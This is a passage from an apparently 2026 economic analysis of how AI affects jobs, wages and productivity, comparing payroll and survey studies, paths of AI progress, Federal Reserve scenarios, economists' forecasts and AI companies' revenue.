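Even a shortfall of 19 percent would barely show in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed groups at the start, so the missing jobs are at most about 1 percent of employment. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall during the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

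The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer beginners. Young workers in the most exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than those in the least exposed. Layoff statistics would miss this kind of displacement because they don't count people who were never hired.

Two details suggest that AI is a cause of the declines. First, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks. Second, the age pattern makes sense if AI is best at knowledge that someone has written down. A new accountant has mostly textbook knowledge, which AI can also supply, while a 45-year-old accountant has also learned things on the job, such as which client always hides a bad quarter.

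Other details weaken the case that AI is responsible. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 points to 9. The adjustment would remove part of AI's own effect if AI replaces what colleges teach, but it would correctly remove an unrelated effect if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

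Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, which erased that gain and left them about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed.

The most serious doubt is that the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data, but in a large Census Bureau survey it was about 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. They also report that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. They do not claim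 to have shown that AI caused the gap.

### The graduates of 2026

Two studies from September 2026 seem to contradict each other about new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by field of study. For those most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

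Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the national household survey to study unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. It did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

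Both results can be true. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, even if the shop pays far less than an agency would have. A loss in a few subjects also looks smaller when averaged over all graduates. If the most exposed subjects accounted for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in those graduates' employment rate would lower the overall rate by one point, which a survey with few recent graduates could easily miss.

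### Wages in exposed work

Pay has held up better than hiring. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Davis, who found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. In the payroll data, base pay grew at a similar rate in more and less exposed jobs.

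Steady average pay is weak evidence that workers are doing well. Suppose a firm employs one senior at £60,000 and one junior at £40,000, an average of £50,000. If the junior leaves and the firm does not hire a replacement, average pay rises to £60,000, although nobody has had a raise and one job has gone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by separating people who stayed in their jobs from new hires. Among those who stayed, pay rose a little more slowly in exposed occupations at every age. Starting pay for young people was not clearly linked to exposure. Employers rarely cut salaries, so a fall in demand for beginners may reduce vacancies before it lowers pay. The payroll figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that AI affects most.

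This also helps explain how graduates in the Census Bureau data could lose 13 percent of their earnings while wages in exposed work held steady. Graduates hired into exposed jobs still earn the usual salary, but some of those who aren't hired earn less elsewhere.

### Why the studies disagree

The economists Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but they did not find that it was larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. That counts against AI as the cause, because one would expect the firms using it to cut their hiring most. They also estimated that AI chatbots saved workers only about 3 percent of their time on average. At a firm with 100 employees, that equals the work of three people, fewer than usually leave in a year. They estimated that little of the gain reached wages.

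The Danish comparison could still miss some effects. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year. An adopter might also win customers from a rival without AI, so that the rival shrinks instead of the adopter. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, adds that firms choose AI where they expect it to benefit them most, and that a shortage of workers can itself push them to adopt it. A growing firm that is short of staff may therefore adopt AI and hire at the same time. Humlum and Vestergaard published the Danish results in 2025, before the more capable agents of 2026 appeared.

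In 2025, Gimbel's team at the Yale Budget Lab studied whether the whole American workforce was shifting away from occupations exposed to AI, and found the mix of occupations broadly stable. Large-scale displacement should have changed that mix, but a hiring freeze for people under 26 might not change it much.

| Study | What it compares | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | 19 percent shortfall | Other causes; trends at small firms |
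| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish firms with and without generative AI | Early-career decline, but no link with adoption | Effects on firms that have not adopted AI |
| Yale Budget Lab | The national mix of occupations | Broadly stable | Losses in one age group |
| Davis | More and less exposed sectors | Employment lagged, wages did not fall | Lower pay for people who had to work elsewhere |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | Graduates by subject | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13 percent | Effects on older workers |
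| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates' unemployment over time | No significant rise | Graduates in worse-paid jobs |

Better data would settle some of this, but every source has a weakness. Lee points out that fewer people now answer government surveys, that the results come out late, and that they give little detail about tasks. Private records are more detailed and available sooner, but companies collect them for their own purposes, and the firms they cover may not be typical. Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, which can differ greatly from what workers use it for.

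Reviewers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, says AI may be partly to blame for the hard market facing new graduates. The second reading now seems better, because the gap has kept widening for more than three years, well after interest rates peaked, and a study of graduates' earnings also supports it. It is still very uncertain how much AI has contributed, and all the reviewers agree that any effect on total employment has been small.

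Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On the whole, the executives expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies planned to cut routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones planned to add technical jobs. Most firms had done little more than buy AI subscriptions.

### Productivity and the labour share

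American output per hour worked rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In that quarter alone it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. The bureau had first estimated the quarterly rate at 3.6 percent, and a revision that large makes a single quarter a poor guide to whether AI has changed the economy.

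Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous twelve years but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. The pickup came too early for AI to have started it. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* dates it to mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small, and suggests that people changing jobs and starting businesses during the pandemic may have contributed. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude in their review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that the pickup mostly predates generative AI, though they think large effects are likely later.

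CSIS had argued that recent productivity gains came mainly from shorter working hours. That objection fits the latest year less well, because hours rose by 0.2 percent and output by 2.6 percent.

Workers' hourly pay, including benefits, rose by only 0.7 percent after inflation over the same year. The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent at corporations outside finance.

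One would expect the labour share to fall if machines were replacing people, but it had been falling for years before generative AI. Workers as a group were also slightly better off than a year earlier. The record low is therefore consistent with both the early part of an economic transition and the continuation of an old trend.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise output in two ways. Companies spend money on data centres, which creates work for builders and suppliers, and people who use AI may produce more. The spending would raise output even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless.

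In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated the first effect by putting the extra spending into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy and comparing the result with a world without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three quarters of this went on imports, which add nothing to American output. He therefore estimates that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point.

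The stock market boom that came with it roughly doubled the effect on output, because people spend more when their shares rise. Since mid-2024, the two together have raised GDP by a total of about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Explosive growth would add fifty times as much to GDP in a single year.

Furman's estimate leaves out any gains from *using* AI, and he described the signs of those gains as "debatable and not large". He also warned that the estimate comes from one model, and that the effect would roughly reverse if the boom ended and the share gains vanished.

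The boom could be hiding some job losses. An unemployment rate 0.3 points lower means about 500,000 fewer people out of work. If AI had displaced that many people elsewhere, the two effects would cancel out in the national rate, and the losses would appear only if investors stopped building.

### How fast AI is improving at ordinary tasks

Employment figures record what firms have already done. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), by the MIT group whose research supports the case for smooth progress, measured what AI could do at work, whether or not anyone used it. The researchers gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work then gave over 60,000 ratings of how a manager would view the answers, on a scale of 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that the answer was just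 good enough to use without changes.

Leading models reached that standard on about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and on more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Across all the models, 60 percent of answers were usable without changes, but only 27 percent were better than an average worker's.

Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. METR had found a much steeper drop on software and research tasks, where a model might nearly always manage a short task and nearly always fail a long one. When the drop is steep, each new model suddenly masters a further range of tasks, whereas a shallow drop means success rates rise a little on all tasks.

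This difference also changes what a common measure of progress means: the length of task AI can do at a given success rate. On the MIT tasks, doubling the length lowers the success rate by about two percentage points, so a gain of eight to ten points a year is equivalent to four or five doublings. A steady rise in the success rate can therefore look explosive when measured by task length, which Mertens and colleagues find doubles every 2.7 months.

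A rising tide, in which AI improves gradually, gives people more warning than a sudden jump. Suppose a planner writes reports that take a day. If AI's success rate on such reports jumps from 5 to 90 percent in a year, the planner has no reason to retrain until it is too late. If it climbs from 50 to 58 to 66 percent, the planner and the government can see the change coming several years ahead. If the study's trend continued, the failure rate would halve every two to three years, and the success rate would reach between 88 and 97 percent by 2030.

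Steady progress in AI could still cause abrupt job losses. If most employers want 95 percent success before they leave a task to a machine, an ordinary year's improvement from 94 to about 95.5 percent could lead them all to automate it at once. AI is also improving in most occupations at the same time, so displaced workers would have fewer safe jobs to move into.

The study covers less work than its size suggests. It included only tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, so most manual work is missing. Repair and maintenance scored highest, at 69 percent, but that score applies only to the written part of the job. Raters also judged single answers, so the study did not test whether a model could get a whole week's work right, as an employee has to.

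It is also out of date, because its newest results are from the third quarter of 2025, before Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mertens and colleagues treat their forecast for 2030 as an upper bound because progress might slow, but METR's later evidence of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that the forecast could be too low.

### The four views against this record

Narayanan and Acemoglu, who expect gradual change, predicted capable models, shallow use and small effects on jobs and productivity, and the figures show all three. The fall in entry-level hiring fits their view less well if AI caused it, because it began within a few years of ChatGPT's release, much sooner than the history of factory electrification would suggest.

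Erdil and Besiroglu expect job losses and growth to rise together as AI spreads through ordinary work. There are faint signs of job losses in young people's employment and of faster growth in productivity. But the productivity pickup began before generative AI, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so his view could be right even if little had happened by now. He makes the clearest prediction about what should come next, which is that larger job losses should bring visibly faster growth.

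Chace's early account has been the least accurate. He imagined that almost all of America's professional drivers would be out of work by 2025. In his later account, he predicts nearly full employment until machines can do the last human jobs, which fits an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent. He also predicts that people will have to change jobs increasingly often. Payroll data show that hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022, but in his scenario the rapid changes do not begin until the 2030s.

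Kokotajlo's view fits the record mainly because it predicts so little before the change. The boom in data-centre construction also fits his view, but companies would build just as much if they were wrong about what AI will do.

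## How job losses would differ with the path of AI progress

Current employment figures are consistent with several paths of AI progress. AI could stall, keep improving steadily, improve quickly at office work while robotics lags, or take over its own development. Two of these paths could eliminate the same number of jobs and still affect workers very differently.

### Why speed matters apart from the total

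The number of people out of work because of AI at any moment is roughly:

people out of work = jobs lost per year × years each person needs to find another

The United States has about 160 million people in work, based on Karger and colleagues' figure of about 270 million people aged 16 and over and November's participation and unemployment rates. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose AI eliminates 2 percent of these jobs a year, or 3.2 million, and each person needs half a year to find another. About 1.6 million people would then be out of work at any time, or 1 percent of the labour force. If AI instead eliminates 10 percent a year, or 16 million jobs, and the search takes a year and a half because so many people are looking at once, 24 million people would be out of work at any time. That is 14 percent of the labour force, on top of those who are unemployed for other reasons.

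Both cases can eliminate the same number of jobs. Losing 2 percent of the original jobs every year for 25 years eliminates half of them, as does losing 10 percent every year for five years. But the faster loss puts fifteen times as many people out of work at once.

Retirement also makes slow job losses easier to manage. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. When an occupation shrinks by 2 percent a year, employers can avoid dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners. When it shrinks by 10 percent a year, they have to dismiss about three people for every one who retires.

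The formula works only if displaced people eventually find jobs. If they don't, the number out of work keeps growing. Some would also stop looking, and would then no longer be counted in the unemployment rate.

### If progress stalls near today's level

Job losses would continue even if AI stopped improving, because most firms have barely started using the AI that already exists. Narayanan thinks people would need a couple of decades to put it to full use. The jobs most at risk would be those where AI already performs well, mistakes do little harm and lower prices attract few new customers, such as processing routine insurance claims. Beginners would probably be affected first, because there would be fewer job openings.

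If today's AI could eliminate 15 percent of American jobs, and firms took 20 years to do it, they would cut 1.2 million jobs a year. If each worker took six months to find a new job, about 600,000 people would be out of work at a time. Most of those laid off could find other work, because AI would not be gaining the ability to do the jobs they moved into. Average pay would probably hold up, although a clerk who moved into a worse-paid job would still be poorer.

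A stall could cause much more unemployment in the short run by ending the investment boom. Investors have paid for data centres and bid up shares because they expect better AI. If they stopped expecting it, construction workers and electricians might lose their jobs first, followed by shop and restaurant staff as shareholders cut their spending. Furman estimates that a crash would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

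### If progress continues steadily

On this path, jobs would tend to disappear first where mistakes do the least harm. A marketing firm may accept a bad draft one time in ten, but a payroll office cannot pay one employee in ten the wrong amount.

The MIT study of written tasks allows a rough timetable. Suppose leading models' failure rate keeps halving about every two and a half years, from a little under 30 percent in late 2025. Work that tolerates one failure in ten would then be ready for automation around 2029, one in a hundred around 2038, and one in a thousand around 2046. Faster progress would bring these dates forward, and slow adoption would delay the job losses that follow.

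This would give people time to change jobs, but their new jobs might not last. Someone who left marketing in 2029 for work that tolerates one error in a hundred would have about nine years before machines were good enough to do that too. A 30-year-old might have to change occupation two or three times, and would lose some of the pay that comes with experience each time.

Pay would probably rise at first and could fall once machines did most tasks, as in Korinek and Suh's formula.

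### If office work changes fast and robots lag

Events in 2026 look most like this path. Robots are improving quickly but are well behind AI that works on a screen. In November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

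A success rate of 96 percent may not be enough to leave a robot unsupervised. A worker who packs one part a minute handles 480 in an eight-hour shift, and a robot with that success rate would fail about 19 times. One person could perhaps look after several such robots, so some packers' jobs are already at risk. A plumber's job is much safer, because every house is different and a mistake can flood it. The score of 61 is probably a better guide to how soon a robot could handle such variety, though a simulation leaves out much of what makes real houses difficult.

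Clerks, customer service agents, paralegals, programmers and analysts would lose work first on this path, possibly within a few years. According to Karger and colleagues, about a fifth of the American labour force, or roughly 34 million people, works in business and analytical jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared over five years, 3.4 million people would lose work each year, which is about 2 percent of all American jobs but 10 percent of the jobs in this group. If these workers quickly found other kinds of work, about 1.7 million would be unemployed at a time. If they kept looking for office jobs and took a year and a half to find them, 5.1 million would be.

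Displaced office workers could find other work, but often at lower pay. About 77 million Americans are in care and service occupations. If all 17 million displaced office workers joined them, the supply of workers would grow by 22 percent. Pay would fall unless demand for care and services grew as well, which it might if cheaper office work left households with more to spend. Skilled trades pay better, but an electrician needs years of training. If displaced accountants took care jobs at half their old salary, household incomes would fall before unemployment rose.

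Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports a similar worry among economists at a Federal Reserve conference in November, who called the use of AI "wide but shallow" and warned that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock". The original China shock was the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. The factories were concentrated in certain towns, which suffered lasting harm while the country as a whole stayed close to full employment. Office jobs are also concentrated, mostly in cities.

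### If an intelligence explosion occurs

AI researchers and programmers at a few companies would be the first to lose their jobs, but they are too few to show up in national figures. Other office workers could lose their jobs within a year or two once computing power was no longer scarce. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI able to do all office work could exist before 2028. Manual workers would follow as robot factories multiplied, probably in the 2030s.

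The formula for the number out of work would then no longer apply. Suppose 40 percent of American jobs, or 64 million, disappeared over four years, and the rest of the economy could hire only 4 million people a year. The number out of work would grow by 12 million a year and reach 48 million, or 29 percent of the labour force, however hard people looked for jobs. At the worst point of the Great Depression, about 25 percent were out of work.

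Manual work would protect people from job loss only temporarily. In the earlier example, where robot output doubles every year, someone who began a four-year apprenticeship at the start would have perhaps five good years before robots did more than a third of the world's work. If robots lagged for decades, the same apprenticeship could support a whole career.

Pay for office work would fall towards the cost of the computing that could do the same work, while electricians and builders might earn more than ever until robots could replace them. After that, pay would depend on whether better technology raised it more than shortages of land and materials lowered it.

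Some researchers who model very capable AI don't expect output to explode. RAND, a research organisation, compared a future of autonomous AI agents with one of narrow tools that help people work. Its simulations up to 2045 suggest that embracing agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. That would be extraordinarily fast growth by American standards, but far short of 30 percent a year.

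### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

On 16 November 2026, Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, described three possible futures in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*. He used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) explains that an executive order from President Trump requires federal agencies to use that term.

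- **Shared gains.** AI raises productivity, and both workers and owners benefit. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays close to full employment.
- **Displacement.** Growth is also above average, but AI replaces some jobs, and displaced workers have trouble moving to others. Unemployment rises above the level that the Fed regards as full employment.
- **Disappointment.** After heavy investment, expected returns and share prices fall. The economy slows, with what Warsh called "a more notable rise in unemployment".

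Unemployment rises most in the scenario where AI falls short of expectations. According to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026), the economy eventually recovers in that scenario, but without the productivity gains investors had hoped for. This resembles the stall described above. The displacement scenario fits steady progress, or fast progress in offices alone. Unemployment in that scenario comes partly from the difficulty of changing jobs, which implies that there are still jobs to change to. None of the three scenarios therefore covers an intelligence explosion.

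Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*) and thought the most accurate scenario was probably one he had not described. He also said that AI might differ from electricity and the combustion engine because it could help produce ideas. He cited estimates that American research effort has grown more than 20-fold since the 1930s, while its productivity has fallen even more.

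Michael Barr, a Fed governor, had described a harsher possibility in February. One of his three scenarios was a "jobless boom", though he also thought AI could help jobseekers (Fortune, 2026). In the boom, according to AI Coachella Valley's *The Fed Maps Three AI Futures* (2026), AI agents replace huge numbers of professional and service workers, while self-driving vehicles and robots take over transport and factory work. The gains go to AI specialists and owners of capital, and everyone else is "essentially unemployable". This scenario is very close to Chace's economic singularity, and it does not require AI to improve itself.

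### What economists and AI experts forecast

The survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, is the most detailed attempt to attach numbers to different speeds of progress. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the economists and AI experts contacted completed it. The sample may therefore be unrepresentative, even though the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

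Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, whether or not anyone used it. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table compares the scenarios with AI in December 2026.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days | AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures |
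| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelancer | AI writes almost all the code at leading AI companies, with people directing it |
| Robots and vehicles | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Help in any home or factory | 96 percent success packing car parts; California bars Waymo from freeways |
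| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% | |

AI is therefore already close to the rapid scenario in mathematics, but it has not reached the moderate one in driving, and probably not in household robotics. Many respondents expected this unevenness. Those who departed from the scenarios' wording most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. The 14 percent probability that economists gave the rapid scenario now looks low for office work, but less so for the scenario as a whole.

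Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving slow progress a 45 percent chance and rapid progress 13 percent. The public gave rapid progress 18 percent. All groups considered rapid progress the least likely of the three.

Economists' median forecasts changed surprisingly little between the scenarios:

| | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
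| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Labour share, 2050 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, 2050 | $93,000 | $92,000 | $95,000 | $100,000 |

The effect on jobs appears mainly as a fall in labor force participation. In their overall forecast, economists expected participation to fall from 62.6 percent at the start of 2025 to 61.0 percent in 2030 and 58.3 percent in 2050. They expected 61.5 and 59.2 percent in those years if AI progress was slow, and about 59 and 55 percent if it was rapid. The 4.2-point gap between slow and rapid progress in 2050 equals about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. By November 2026, participation had already fallen halfway to the overall forecast for 2030, mostly for reasons other than AI.

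Even with rapid progress, these medians would not amount to an economic transition. If 55 percent of adults were in the labour force and 6 percent of those were unemployed, about 52 percent of adults would have jobs, compared with 59 percent now. Economists expected care and service work to grow to 57 percent of the labour force by 2050, and industrial and skilled manual work to shrink to 8 percent. They ranked personal care and health workers near the top for growth up to 2030, and clerks, machine operators and assemblers near the bottom. These rankings were unrelated to a standard measure of each occupation's exposure to language models.

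AI experts expected rapid progress to bring bigger changes than economists did. They forecast growth of 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 3.5 percent. For 2050, they forecast unemployment of 8 percent and a labour share of 40 percent. No group's median forecast was close to explosive growth.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario, in which machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. 94 percent of the labour force could still have work twenty years later only if adoption remained very slow or customers wanted people to do a great many jobs. Economists mostly cited slow adoption, along with ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's historical graphs may have anchored respondents to past trends.

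The medians also don't show how uncertain economists were. Their typical 80 percent range for labour force participation in 2050 after rapid AI progress ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that forecasters mostly agree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, but not about whether it will arrive. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their survey.

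They imagine picking an economist at random, then a scenario according to that economist's probabilities, then an outcome from the economist's forecast for that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a wide spread of outcomes. They then calculate how much of the spread, measured as variance, comes from each economist's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between economists.

Karger and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters who roughly agree about AI's effects but disagree about how likely rapid progress is. The first expects growth of 8 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance. The second expects 6 percent if progress is rapid and 2.4 percent otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance.

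| Source of the spread | Ann and Bob | Economists: growth, 2030 | Economists: participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person is unsure of the outcome within a scenario | 8% | 79% | 57% |
| People disagree about the outcome within a scenario | 3% | 16% | 40% |
| Each person is unsure which scenario will happen | 78% | 5% | 4% |
| People disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

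Disagreement about progress matters more than disagreement about effects for Ann and Bob (11 percent versus 3 percent), but far less for the real economists. Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts arises because each of them is very unsure what would happen even if told how fast AI will improve.

This result depends heavily on who answered. Disagreement about progress has little effect on the growth forecasts partly because hardly anyone in the sample expected progress to change growth much. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If an economist expects rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds only about 0.13 points to the forecast. If the economist expected it to raise growth from 3 to 30 percent, the same change in probability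 would add 3.6 points.

The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so if economists disagree about which of the two is more likely, it counts that as disagreement about effects. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may picture AI that barely meets the description while another pictures superintelligence. Their different forecasts would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences could weaken their conclusion, but think the effect is small.

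A later panel gives them some support. In February 2026, its members rated the rapid scenario as more likely than the survey's respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

Cunningham's view fits the wider public debate better. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71 percent productivity gain over ten years with the 18 percent annual growth in one of Korinek's scenarios. The first disagreement it identifies is over which jobs AI can do. Both findings can be true, because people who expect explosive growth are rare among academic economists but common among those who expect AI to automate everything soon.

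Another, simpler explanation for the cautious forecasts is that people can accept a scenario without thinking through what it means. Cunningham admits to something like this in *Taking AGI Literally* (2026). After two years of work on the economics of AI, he felt he had never really asked what would follow if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks "things would go bananas".

### The policies they support

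Karger and colleagues also asked how six policies would change participation in 2030. The table gives economists' median estimates for five of them.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Change in participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for two years to retrain displaced workers | 72% | 79% | +0.5 to +1 point |
| Unemployment benefit of 75 percent of past salary for up to 18 months | 62% | 64% | None |
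| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37% | 48% | −2 points |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 31% | 55% | None |
| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | 14% | 57% | +1 to +2 points |

The sixth was a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure. Economists expected only this project and retraining to raise growth, by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

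Economists preferred help for particular workers, while the public also supported help for everyone. The two groups disagreed most about the job guarantee, even though economists expected it to bring more people into the labour force than any other policy. Many economists disliked the basic income because they thought it would discourage work and because a 15 percent sales tax would pay for it.

Retraining makes sense if AI progresses slowly enough that the jobs people train for still exist when they finish. Several economists doubted that retraining programmes could keep up if AI advanced rapidly. The survey asked whether respondents supported each policy without specifying how fast AI would progress, so an economist who opposed a basic income might still want one if most office jobs disappeared. Some respondents thought that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable.

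## How economic change acts back on AI progress, and whether policy can treat the two apart

The economic changes that AI causes also affect its progress. Customers who gain from using AI help pay for the chips that train the next model, and voters who fear for their jobs can elect politicians who want to stop AI development.

### Who pays for the computing power

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. It reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider that a reasonable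 forecast, but they conclude that either growth will slow before then or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

This loop doesn't require anyone to lose a job. Suppose a firm pays $6,000 a year for AI that replaces a clerk earning $60,000. If all $105 billion came from deals like that, AI would have replaced 17.5 million clerks. Employment figures show no such loss, so most customers are probably paying for help with work that people still do.

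Investors hope for much more. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic put its total addressable market, the most that sellers could earn if every possible customer bought, at $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world economy. Firms would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI also saved them a great deal in wages.

AI revenue covers only part of the cost of the chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, the news agency Xinhua reported in November. That was more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in a year. Large technology companies pay for many of these chips with money from their other businesses, and investors supply much of the rest. Anthropic's public offering in November, the largest ever, raised $81 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right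 When It Desperately Needs Growth*). That is more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its July pace. AI progress currently depends at least as much on what investors expect automation to earn as on what it has earned so far.

### If customers stopped gaining

OpenAI's recent difficulties suggest how a slowdown might begin. According to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target. The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. When this news came out on 4 December, shares in Nvidia fell 8 percent and those in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12 percent, though a Senate hearing the day before had also unsettled investors.

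This does not show that customers have stopped benefiting from AI. Some early users disliked GPT-6.2, and Google and Anthropic were competing hard for OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's shares were 45 percent above their offer price that day.

If customers everywhere stopped gaining, AI progress would probably slow gradually, because existing chips would keep running and companies could spend their savings for a while. OpenAI has about $130 billion and expects to use up $45 billion this year. At that rate, its money would last almost three years. But it has also agreed to spend about $750 billion on computing up to 2030, according to *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI* in the investor newsletter Sharp (2026). Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its present revenue. If OpenAI could not pay, its suppliers would lose expected income and might build fewer data centres.

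Even flat spending by customers could slow progress, because each further improvement in AI has cost more than the last. If a company must double its own spending every year to keep improving at the same pace, $50 billion this year becomes $100 billion next year and $200 billion the year after. If revenue stays at $50 billion, investors would have to supply the other $150 billion in the third year.

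A slump would delay an intelligence explosion more if Erdil is right than if Kokotajlo is. Erdil expects AI to need many more chips and years of data from ordinary work, and disappointed customers would not fund the chips or supply the data. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their research soon, and their software might then keep improving on chips they already own.

### Job fears and demands to slow AI

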